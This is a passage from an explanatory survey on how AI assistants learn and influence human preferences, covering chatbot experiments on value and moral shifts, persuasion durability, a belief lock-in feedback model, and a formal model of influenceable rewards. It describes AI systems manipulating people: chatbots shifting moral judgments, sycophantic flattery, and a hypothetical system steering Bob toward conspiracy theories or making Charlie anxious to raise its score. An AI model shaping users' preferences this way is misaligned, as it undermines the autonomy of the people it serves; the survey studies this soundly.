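where β measures how reliably the learner picks what seems best. The learner's estimates start out wrong but converge to the true rewards. Here the predictor can recover the differences between all the rewards by counting how often the learner chooses each option. If β is 1 and a viewer watches thrillers 60 per cent of the time, comedies 30 per cent and documentaries 10 per cent, thrillers are better than comedies by ln(60/30), or about 0.69, and comedies are better than documentaries by ln(30/10), or about 1.10.

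Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this method's average error approaches zero if the learner's estimates improve fast enough, because early mistakes make up a shrinking share of the record. The guarantee is weaker if the learner rarely chooses some of the options. It also requires the predictor to know β, since the same record would imply differences half as large if β were 2. Similar guarantees for two other measures of the predictor's error, including how good its best guess is, remain conjectures.

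Because the rewards are fixed, the method can weight all choices equally, which would be a mistake if the viewer's taste were drifting.

A predictor can learn more from a no-regret learner if it knows how that learner explores. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* for two common types of bandit algorithm, assuming that the predictor also knows the average reward of the best option. The longer the learner takes to give up on an option, the closer that option probably was to the best one. If a viewer who follows such a method alternates between comedies and thrillers for two months before dropping comedies, the two were probably close in value. If they drop documentaries after two evenings, the gap was probably large. If a person instead explores for a fixed number of tries and then commits, their choices reveal which option won, but not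 by how much.

Guo and colleagues also showed that the observer's error can't generally shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of times the learner is expected to try the inferior option. A very efficient learner tries it only about log(T) times in T rounds. Halving this bound takes four times as many tries, so such a learner would need to go from 100 rounds to 100 million, for example. An observer can therefore learn less about the alternatives from people who are better at finding what they like.

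In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) aim to recover only what the learner currently believes about the options. They study learners that choose at random in proportion to how promising each option seems, as Thompson sampling does. If the observer can estimate those probabilities and knows roughly how the learner forms them, it can work out how much better the learner thinks one option is than another. This works only while the learner is still exploring, because once it picks one option nearly every time, very different beliefs produce almost the same behaviour. The beliefs may also be mistaken. For example, a viewer whose first two documentaries were bad may wrongly conclude that they dislike all documentaries.

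In its strict form, this explanation doesn't fit the kidney study, because the participants never saw what happened to their patients. They could only have been learning about their own priorities. An assistant's user does experience results, and their reactions can help separate learning from drift. If a user rated documentaries poorly from the start and then stopped watching them, they were probably finding out what they liked, and the assistant can check less often as the evidence builds. If the early ratings were good and later ones fell, the user's taste has probably changed, and the early ratings are out of date.

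## An experiment on whether chatbots shift people's value priorities

Participants in the kidney study changed their answers without anyone advising them. An assistant, however, talks to the user whose preferences it is learning, and the conversation may change what the user wants. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether this happens even when a chatbot is told not to recommend anything.

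### Ten minutes with a thinking partner

The participants were 200 American adults, randomly divided into four groups of 50. Everyone completed three rounds in one session of about half an hour. In each round, they read a real dilemma from an online forum, wrote at least 30 words of advice and filled in a values questionnaire. All the dilemmas set personal interests against obligations to others. In one, a person had to choose between taking a better-paid job elsewhere and staying in a city their partner liked. In another, a 23-year-old had arranged to move out although he provided most of the care for a sibling with a learning disability.

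The groups differed only in the second round. Before writing their advice, three groups discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed. The chatbots had to act as a "thinking partner" and leave the recommendation to the participant, and their instructions named no values. The control group read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

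The questionnaire was based on Schwartz's scheme. In each round, participants read 19 new descriptions of people and rated from 1 to 6 how similar they were to each person. Rahman and colleagues combined openness to change and self-enhancement into a score for personal focus, and conservation and self-transcendence into a score for social focus. Their main measure was the personal score minus the social score, so zero means equal weight on both.

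All four groups started slightly on the social side. After the second round, people who had used ChatGPT had moved 0.43 points towards personal focus compared with the control group, while the shift was 0.38 points for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. These shifts equal 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 standard deviations of the starting scores. The fastest average trend in the Dutch panel was 0.02 standard deviations a year, so shifts of this size would equal about 20 years of that trend if they lasted.

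Most of the movement came from self-enhancement (achievement and power). People's ratings of self-transcendence, which includes caring about others, hardly changed, but were lower relative to the other ratings because those had risen.

In the third round, everyone advised on a new dilemma without AI, which took about six minutes including the questionnaire. The chatbot groups now differed from the control group by between −0.06 and 0.08 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The gap closed because the chatbot groups fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points while the control group rose by 0.11. With groups of 50, each difference has a margin of error of about 0.26 points, so a shift of 0.2 points could remain.

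The new dilemma makes the fading harder to interpret. The effect may have worn off with time, or it may have applied only to the dilemma people had discussed. Asking them again about the second dilemma would have helped distinguish these explanations.

The cause of the shift is also uncertain. Rahman and colleagues suspect that it reflects the values of Western, educated and rich societies, which earlier tests have found in chatbots' answers. But they did not measure whether the chatbots in their experiment gave more attention to personal interests. The chatbot groups also spent about four minutes longer on the second round, and a live chatbot could raise points that the control text left out. A control group that spent the extra time writing down its own thoughts would have shown how much of the effect came from thinking for longer.

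### What did not change

People can move in the same direction without becoming more alike. Rahman and colleagues found no detectable convergence in which values people ranked above others. However, by the third round, people in the chatbot groups differed less in how sharply they separated their most and least important values.

Participants' advice did not converge either. People who had used the same chatbot wrote advice that was no more alike than the control group's, even though each person's advice shared more words and ideas with their own conversation than with someone else's conversation with the same chatbot about the same dilemma. A developer who checked only whether users' writing was becoming uniform would have missed the shift in their values.

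Participants' opinions of the chatbots did not predict whose value priorities shifted. They rated all three chatbots favourably on measures such as trustworthiness, likeability and intelligence. Together, seven of these ratings explained 7.5 per cent of the variation in the shift, which could easily be chance. A sample of 150 might miss a modest connection, but these results give an assistant no reason to assume that satisfied users have not been influenced.

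### Chatbots with a target

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot to change people's moral judgments. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong, with an average age of 23, rated the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. After each rating, the participant spoke with a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, a neutral chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs.

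Forty-seven participants rated the acts again about two weeks later. Where the chatbot had argued for leniency, their average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and was 6.81 at the follow-up. The chatbot had also argued to 26 people that some acts were worse than they thought, and their ratings of those acts rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67.

The immediate effect looks real, but the evidence that it lasted is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When people answer again, high ratings often fall and low ones often rise because some of the first answers were unusually extreme, an effect called regression to the mean. Since the chatbot always argued against the first rating, regression would look like successful persuasion. It would not show in the average of all the control ratings, because the rises and falls cancel out.

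Teng and colleagues therefore split the control ratings into high and low ones. They found no regression during the session, but over the next two weeks the high control ratings fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues interpret this as persistence, but the gap between the two narrowed, and they do not report how large a gap remained.

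Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoided this problem by choosing the direction of persuasion at random. First, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with a chatbot and judged it again. Roughly half of the participants had a chatbot that reasoned from moral rules, and the others had one that reasoned from consequences. Each person had about 49 exchanges with the chatbot. Afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their leaning towards rules and by 0.98 in their leaning towards consequences. When they judged the dilemmas alone two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

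This is better evidence that a moral shift can last for two weeks. However, people judged the same 20 dilemmas every time, so some may have remembered particular answers or arguments. New dilemmas in the last session would have shown whether their general reasoning had changed.

### Political persuasion after weeks and months

Experiments on political persuasion are much larger, and some follow people for longer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a chatbot's arguments for immigration still had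 a detectable effect after five weeks.

The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI systems with laypeople, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI systems were more persuasive than every group. Five to ten months later, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again. The AI systems' effect on participants' agreement had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

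In a separate experiment, an AI system persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity. The average gift was 21 pence higher than after a conversation about something else. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, they found no remaining effect.

Shifts in feeling may fade sooner. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had Democrats talk to a chatbot that answered as a typical Republican but had no instruction to persuade them. Their warmth towards Republicans was 0.46 standard deviations higher than that of a control group that had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot. A week later, the difference was 0.05 standard deviations and no longer significant.

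| Experiment | What shifted | Delay before follow-up | Effect at first | Effect at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Personal focus | One task | 0.31 to 0.43 points | Not detectable |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Warmth towards the other party | One week | 0.46 standard deviations | Not detectable |
| Lyu and colleagues | Leaning towards rules | Two weeks | 0.90 standard deviations | 0.53 |
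| Lyu and colleagues | Leaning towards consequences | Two weeks | 0.98 standard deviations | 0.73 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Opinions on policies | One month | 100 per cent | 36 to 42 per cent |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Opinions on policies | Five to ten months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |

The political results suggest that persuasion does not fade at a constant rate. If people lost 60 per cent of the remaining effect every month, about 1 per cent would be left after five months, but the last experiment found about 14 per cent left after five to ten months. The comparison is rough because the models and issues differed. Most of the initial effect may be temporary, while a small part lasts much longer.

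### Active for the moment or changed for good

Rahman and colleagues explain why their result faded quickly by distinguishing a person's general ranking of values, which changes slowly, from the values active during a decision. Which values are active depends on the situation and what the person was just thinking about, and those values best predict the person's choice. Someone who has spent ten minutes discussing careers may give more weight to achievement in the next decision, then return to their usual priorities.

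Persuasion on a particular issue can last longer because a person who learns a new argument about immigration, for example, may remember it the next time the subject comes up. In the 2026 political experiments, the most persuasive conversations were those with the most factual claims, whether or not the claims were true. Remembered arguments might explain why changes in policy opinions partly lasted while changes in general priorities did not. But nobody has tested that explanation directly, and the experiments also differed in what the chatbots were told to do.

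A temporarily active value is a problem for an assistant mainly if the assistant stores it in the user's long-term profile. If the assistant asks about priorities at the end of each conversation, and its conversations always push users towards personal focus, every answer will be biased in the same direction. Averaging many answers does not remove this bias. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring priorities before a conversation, through a separate channel, or again after a delay.

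A delay does not solve everything, because people can make decisions with permanent effects during a temporary shift. A user who asks for help with a job offer, for example, may accept it within the hour, before their priorities shift back.

### Why ten minutes says little about months

A lasting effect too small to detect in a short experiment could still accumulate. Suppose that 1 per cent of a 0.4-point shift remained after each conversation. That 0.004 points would be far below the 0.26-point margin of error, but if the remainders added up, a year of daily conversations would move a person by about 1.5 points on a six-point scale. The ten-minute result is also compatible with people getting used to a chatbot's emphasis and no longer responding to it.

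Reactions to chatbots change with repeated use, but not always in the same direction, so a first session cannot show how they will change. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people felt closer to a chatbot over successive sessions and told it more about themselves. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people had seven short conversations with a chatbot over three weeks. Over time, they found it less attractive as company and told it less about themselves.

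Longer trials have so far concentrated on wellbeing and relationships. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) used the same trial to study whether people would turn to AI or a human for support, and found that these preferences shifted even when people had not chosen to get support from AI.

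In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,400 American adults had either no AI conversations or 12 conversations over three weeks with a flattering, challenging or neutral chatbot. The flattering chatbot made contact with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying. These preferences are narrower than Schwartz's values, but an assistant might try to learn them. If it found that a user preferred its advice to a friend's, that preference might be a result of its own flattery.

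Two other studies come closer to a test of value change. *Talk2AI* (2026) followed 770 Italian adults through four waves of persuasive conversations. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared a single session with four weeks of daily use, and surveyed the single-session group again after a month without AI. The 2025 study measured outcomes such as loneliness and depression, but not broad value priorities. To test for lasting value change, researchers could measure people's values, assign them to months of chatbot use or none, and measure their values again several weeks after the last conversation.

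### When the question changes the answer

Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's reported values changed after they reflected on them or just answered questions about them. In their own experiment, answering three questionnaires may have made participants pay more attention to their values. Everyone answered the same number, so this is unlikely to explain the difference between the chatbot groups and the control group. But it could have contributed to the control group's gradual shift towards personal focus, as could the dilemmas, the writing or chance.

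An assistant could mistake this effect for preference drift. Suppose each questionnaire permanently moves a user's answers by 0.02 points in the same direction. If the assistant asks every week, it will record about one point of change in a year, even if the user's values would otherwise not have changed. It may conclude that the user's values change quickly and start asking more often, which would speed up the change.

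The assistant could test whether its questions change users' preferences by randomly varying how often it asks different users. If the preferences of users who get more questions change more, the questions are part of the cause. The comparison would show the average effect of asking, but not what a particular user would have wanted if the assistant had never asked.

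## The feedback loop between language models and their users' beliefs

The persuasion experiments measured only how chatbots influence people. But developers also train language models on what people write and prefer, so a view that a chatbot has encouraged can return as training data about what people think. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop can end in lock-in, a state in which one set of beliefs or values becomes dominant and very hard to change.

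One explanation for lock-in is double counting. A user who hears a model agree takes this as a second opinion, although the model learned that opinion partly from users. The model's developers then treat the user's firmer answer as fresh evidence of what people believe. Confidence rises on both sides, although nobody has observed anything new. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a similar effect within one conversation, where even a perfectly logical user becomes overconfident if they treat a chatbot's supportive examples as independent evidence.

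### Private observations and combined beliefs

Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model has N agents who all estimate the same unknown number, μ. Each round has three steps:

1. Each agent observes μ with some random error and averages the result with its earlier observations. This average is its private belief.
2. It hears the combined beliefs of the agents it trusts.
3. It merges these with its private belief, giving more weight to more confident sources. The result is its new combined belief, which other agents hear in the next round.

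Agents never see each other's private observations, so they can't tell how much of another agent's confidence comes from evidence and how much from repetition.

Confidence here means precision, or one divided by the variance. If each observation has variance σ², an agent's private confidence after t rounds is p_t = t/σ². Its combined confidence, q, follows the rule

q_(t+1) = p_(t+1) + W · q_t,

where W is the trust matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the share of agent j's stated confidence that agent i accepts. At 0, agent i ignores agent j, and at 1 it takes j's confidence at face value.

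To represent a chatbot and its users, Qiu and colleagues make one agent a language model and the other N − 1 agents people who don't talk to each other. The model trusts each user to the degree λ₁, each user trusts the model to the degree λ₂, and all other entries are zero. They proved that the outcome depends on the product

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂.

If it is 1 or less, everyone's combined belief approaches the truth. If it is greater than 1, the probability of reaching the truth is zero. (The printed theorem refers to private beliefs, but its proof concerns combined ones. Private beliefs always approach the truth, because they are averages of independent observations.)

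### One hundred users and one model

With 100 users and one model, N is 101. If trust is 0.1 in both directions and one user's confidence rises by one unit, the model's confidence rises by a tenth of that, or 0.1. Each of the 100 users' confidence then rises by a tenth of the model's increase, or 0.01, so together the users gain another full unit without making an observation. If trust is 0.11, they gain 1.21 units in the first round, 1.46 in the second and 1.77 in the third.

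| Trust in each direction | Product | Final weight of the first ten rounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | None | The group approaches the truth |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | None | The group approaches the truth but is overconfident |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 61% | The group settles on a false value |
| 0.50 | 25 | Nearly 100% | The group settles on a false value |

At 0.09, the repeats shrink each time and their total stays limited, so new observations keep their influence. At 0.11, the repeats grow by about 10 per cent a round, so early observations grow for longer than late ones. In the long run, everything observed after round 50 carries less than 1 per cent of the weight. The group becomes more and more certain of an estimate that has almost stopped improving. When Qiu and colleagues simulated a product of 1.1, all 15 runs settled on a false value.

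However, "false" only means the group doesn't reach exactly the right number. Suppose each observation typically misses by 10 points and only the users observe. With trust of 0.11, the final estimate is about as accurate as an average of 21 rounds of 100 observations, so it typically misses by 0.2 points.

Lock-in does more damage when people share an early mistake. If a rumour shifted everyone's first ten observations by 10 points, about 6 points of the error would be permanent. The group would also fail to track changing preferences. If μ represented what users want and changed after round 50, the group's belief would move less than 1 per cent of the way to the new value.

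### How much trust the loop needs

Qiu and colleagues warn that having many users doesn't necessarily make the threshold easy to pass. With a million users, the product of the two trust levels only has to exceed one in a million, but people tend to give each individual less weight as a group grows. For example, a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a talk with five friends.

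Lock-in also depends on whether training adds up users' confidence or averages it. If a model gives each of 100 users a weight of 1/100, the product is λ₂. Lock-in then requires users to give the model's stated confidence more than its full weight, however many users there are. Qiu and colleagues don't measure either kind of trust in a real system, so the theorem shows that lock-in is possible but not that current chatbots are near the threshold.

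Personalisation doesn't remove the risk of lock-in. For an assistant that learns from one user, N = 2, so lock-in occurs if λ₁ · λ₂ is greater than 1. This requires at least one side to trust the other more than itself. An assistant that treats every answer as conclusive could do so.

Experiments suggest that users' trust starts high and is slow to fall. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people relied on language models they had never used, and reduced their reliance only after learning the right answers. Even when they knew a model had argued for a false position four times in a row, most kept relying on it to some extent unless they were already very confident in their own answer. In a month-long study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people's agreement with an AI system rose from a little over 20 per cent to 28.5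 per cent, while their independent thinking stayed about the same.

People's trust in AI predictions has limits, though. In *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026), groups judged news stories after seeing the same AI prediction. A wrong prediction pulled most groups towards the wrong answer, but the members of a group rarely all agreed with it.

### A simulation in ordinary language

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents, all played by the language model GPT-4.1 Nano. Each agent held a one-sentence opinion on a topic from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. One of the four topics was whether a shrinking population would be good for young people. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which based its view on the agents' opinions. The agents then revised their opinions according to how much they had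 been told to trust the authority.

Another model placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds, the opinions had clustered near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four topics. On one topic, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9. The same thing happened in eight runs, including some with different starting opinions.

The instructions may have produced some of this convergence. They described the authority to agents as an expert, required agents to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words, and required the authority to choose one of the existing opinions. Copying from a shared pool reduces variety even if nobody counts evidence twice. The agents also had no private observations, so no new evidence could correct them. The simulation shows that a group can converge on its own recycled opinions, but it doesn't test whether double counting is the cause.

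### A year of real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 between April 2023 and April 2024. They had 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users, and removed nearly 98,000 that looked like automated use. If the loop was narrowing people's ideas, users' messages should have become less varied, especially after new model versions were released.

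A language model listed the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change" or "government research", producing about 5.4 million. The researchers arranged these in a tree with specific ideas at the bottom and broad clusters at the top. Their main analysis used the 2.5 per cent most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

They measured diversity by drawing random pairs of concepts from users' messages and finding the smallest cluster that contained both. The formula is

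D = 1 − log(average of |T| / |C|) / log |T|,

where |T| is the number of concepts in the tree and |C| the number in that cluster. If every pair is so unrelated that only the whole tree contains both, D is 1. In a tree of a million concepts, D is 0.5 if every pair shares a cluster of 1,000, and it is 0 if all the concepts are identical.

Qiu and colleagues studied the effect of new model versions by fitting one curve to the period before each switch and another to the period after, then testing whether the slope changed abruptly. Most other influences on users change gradually, so an abrupt change suggests that the new version contributed to it.

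| Test on value-related concepts | Result |
|---|---|
| Trend over the whole period, GPT-4 | Diversity fell |
| Trend over the whole period, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Diversity rose |
| Slope at three version switches | Turned downward each time |
| Heavy users after version switches | Lower diversity, but not statistically significant (p = 0.07) |

The paper describes the changes at the switches as sudden but sustained drops, although its test measures a change in slope, not a fall on a particular day. The result was weakest for the last GPT-3.5 switch, where three alternative analyses found no significant change and a fourth found a rise that just missed significance. For heavy users, all six versions of the analysis gave negative estimates, but only two were significant.

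Among people who used the chatbots only a little, those who had more conversations also raised more varied concepts. Qiu and colleagues suggest that new users gradually discover more uses for a chatbot, and that people who find it unhelpful stop early. Either effect could hide or outweigh a narrowing influence from the chatbots.

### Other explanations for the drops

The loop requires new versions to have learned from people whom earlier versions influenced. In a summary for general readers, Qiu and colleagues say that the new versions were trained on updated human data. But OpenAI lists September 2021 as the knowledge cutoff for both GPT-3.5 versions introduced at the switches. That was more than a year before ChatGPT's release, so their general training data could not have contained opinions that ChatGPT had shaped. This objection doesn't apply to the GPT-4 switch, and even with GPT-3.5,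 developers may have created the loop by using recent conversations or ratings in later fine-tuning.

A new version can also change what users write without changing what they believe. For example, people may stop making political requests if it refuses more of them, and it may attract different users if it is better at programming. These changes would start with the switch to the new version, just as the effects of a feedback loop would.

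It is also uncertain who the users were. Ai2, the research institute behind WildChat, lists selection bias among the dataset's limitations and says the chat service mainly attracted developers and others in information technology, although Qiu and colleagues describe the dataset as free of self-selection bias. According to *WildChat* (2024), people got free access in exchange for agreeing to share their conversations. They needed no account, and the dataset distinguishes them by technical traces such as IP addresses, so one recorded "user" may be several people.

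The most serious problem is that the measure tracks the subjects people discuss, not their opinions. Two people on opposite sides of the abortion debate both contribute the concept "abortion". Users could therefore come to agree completely while discussing as many subjects as before, or discuss fewer subjects without agreeing any more than they did. To detect lock-in, researchers would have to measure the positions people take.

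Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. They recommend randomised experiments, ideally run by companies on their own chatbots. A company could give some users a model retrained on its users' conversations and others a model retrained on equally recent writing by people who don't use chatbots. If the first group's opinions narrowed more over several rounds of retraining, the loop would be the likely cause.

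Later research has tested parts of the loop. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed chat logs from people with delusional beliefs. A model in which person and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the person was the main driver. The strongest influence over time was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. This is good evidence for a loop within conversations, but the users were unusual and the loop did not involve retraining the chatbot.

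Other experiments found no narrowing. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), people's posts were less alike when AI agents took part in the discussion, with an average similarity of 0.30 or 0.31, compared with 0.40 without them. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) reports that people who practised with an AI coach rarely copied its phrases and didn't start to sound like it. These results suggest that contact with AI doesn't always make people more uniform. They don't rule out the loop, because nobody trained a new model on what the participants wrote.

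### Agreement that the learner produced

Even without full lock-in, the loop can make value learning look finished when it isn't. Suppose the e-mail assistant has 100 users, of whom 60 prefer brief replies and 40 prefer detailed ones. The assistant learns the majority preference and writes brief drafts for everyone. Each month, a tenth of those who still prefer detailed replies get used to brief ones and start to prefer them. After a year, about 89 users prefer brief replies.

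The assistant's drafts now suit 89 per cent of users, up from 60 per cent, although the assistant has learned nothing since the first month. A developer would see rising success and growing agreement, which are normally reasons to explore less. Another survey of the same users would only confirm the result, because the assistant has shaped their answers too.

Asking more people helps little if the same assistant has influenced them all. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for how much evidence a group of related sources provides. If k sources are equally accurate and their normally distributed errors have a correlation of r, they are worth

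k / [1 + (k − 1) · r]

independent ones. If the assistant's influence gives users' answers a correlation of 0.5, then 100 users are worth 1.98 independent people and 10,000 users are worth 2.00. Even at a correlation of 0.1, no number of users is worth more than ten.

Counting all related answers as one would be too crude, since each may still add information. Shao and colleagues gave language models six reports from two sources and told them to count each source only once. The instruction improved Claude Haiku 5.5's probability estimates when each source's reports were exact copies, but made them worse when the reports' errors were independent. How much less weight related answers should get depends on how closely they are related, which a developer would have to estimate.

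### What independent evidence would look like

A system could track where each piece of evidence came from. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small language models to distinguish new observations from reports that only repeated old ones. After an observation had been passed on eight times, the models' confidence had shifted about 90 per cent less than that of models with ordinary training. They also responded more accurately to evidence that was new. But the researchers supplied the correct origin of every report and simulated the human participants. Real users often can't say whether a preference came from experience, a friend or an earlier chatbot conversation.

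In Qiu and colleagues' model, private observations remain accurate even when the group's combined belief is locked in. The nearest equivalent for an assistant is evidence about what happened to people rather than what they now think. If the e-mail users' clients keep writing back to ask for missing details, brief replies may serve the users badly, even if the users say they prefer them. However, outcomes can't settle every question of value. They might show that brief replies save ten minutes a day and cause two misunderstandings a month, but not whether the user cares more about the time saved or the misunderstandings.

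A developer needs answers about people's preferences that the assistant hasn't influenced. These could be answers people gave before they started using it. The Dutch panel suggests that records of broad values would stay useful for years, though records of how people like their e-mails drafted may go out of date much sooner. People who have never used the assistant can give current answers, but they may differ from its users in other ways, such as age or occupation.

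A randomly chosen comparison group avoids both problems. Suppose the developer had given the assistant to a random half of 200 interested people. After a year, about 60 of the 100 without it should still prefer brief replies, compared with 89 of the 100 who had it. A difference of 29 people is too large to be chance, and any other circumstances that changed everyone's taste would have changed the comparison group's taste too. The developer could therefore conclude that the assistant had caused much of the agreement.

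The result would show that agreement among users is not a reason to stop exploring. It wouldn't show that the new preference is wrong, since some users may have discovered that brief replies suit them. The developer has to set up the comparison before releasing the assistant widely, and the comparison works only while the people without the assistant don't use similar ones or read much text written by such systems.

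## A formal model of AI systems that can change what people want

A comparison group can show that an assistant has changed its users' preferences, but not which preferences the assistant should serve afterwards. Suppose Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant can follow her earlier request or her present one. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it could also ease her worries about her health, so that she eats badly and is content. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) uses this example to introduce a mathematical model in which a system's actions can change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy.

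### A reward function that depends on the person's state of mind

The model extends the Markov decision process, a standard description of an agent that acts step by step. Such a process has states of the world, actions, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, and a fixed reward function that scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy earns the highest expected total reward over H steps, where H is the horizon.

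Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, θ. Their dynamic-reward process consists of

- S, the states the world can be in;
- Θ, the states of mind the person can be in;
- A, the actions available to the AI system;
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′;
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to that step.

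The state of mind covers anything that affects the person's scores, including beliefs and moods, so changes in it include more than preference drift. Carroll and colleagues define it this broadly because current methods for learning rewards can't cleanly separate preferences from these other influences.

A person in one state of mind can also score what happens to them in another. For example, people have firm views while sober about what their friends should let them do when drunk. A policy is optimal for θ if it has the highest expected total score when R_θ scores every step. The process is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal for every state of mind that the system could bring about, in which case someone has to decide which state of mind to judge by.

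A model could instead treat the person's state of mind as one more fact about the world and keep a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues prove that this is always possible once someone has chosen an objective. In their construction, the state records the whole history, every step but the last earns zero reward, and the last step earns the total that the objective assigns to that history. Because the construction requires an objective to be chosen already, it doesn't help anyone choose one.

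### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his original state of mind.

| Action | Original Bob's score | Converted Bob's score |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Original Bob never wants to see this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while converted Bob always wants to see it, even if he stops being one. No policy is optimal for both, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

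Suppose the system maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time. Original Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but converted Bob scores every later one at 100.

| Steps | Total for doing nothing | Total for always showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influencing Bob therefore pays from the third step. By original Bob's standards, ten steps of conspiracy theories are worth −1,000.

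A defender of this objective could reply that original Bob's first score is too mild, and that if conversion would spoil ten steps, he should object ten times as strongly. But converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the escalation would never end. Adding the scores also assumes that a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other. Carroll and colleagues construct a case where this makes the system influence a person who prefers inaction in both of two states of mind. In the first state, the person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and in the second they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Over ten steps, inaction earns 50 in total, while influencing the person until the last step earns 185, because the second state produces higher scores.

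Most people's intuitions about Bob can reverse when the story changes but the numbers stay the same. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She scores a nudge at −100 when tired but at 100 when energised, and her energised self would want nudges even when she is tired. If the system should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, no formula that uses only the numbers can get both cases right.

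### When a system serves someone's first preferences

Developers could try to remove the incentive by having the system learn what a person wants at the start and score all outcomes by those initial preferences. The system would then not try to change the original Bob's preferences. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when it learned his preferences, its best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he lost interest, it would convert him back. Retraining the system on his current preferences may not help, because if Bob has seen nothing but conspiracy theories, he will probably ask for more.

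Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. It affects one person, whereas the trust-matrix model describes lock-in across a whole group. They imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, which he might otherwise have come to question.

Serving people's original preferences can also drive them away from those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. In it, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and scores each further step at −10. An assistant that serves his original ambition will make him a poet and keep him one, leaving him permanently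 unhappy in a life he no longer wants.

In a stranger example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always falls one short of his target. The system can get him to drink two by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. He now drinks the right amount by his original standard, but he is failing by his new one, and his score has dropped from −1 to −5.

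### Long horizons and short ones

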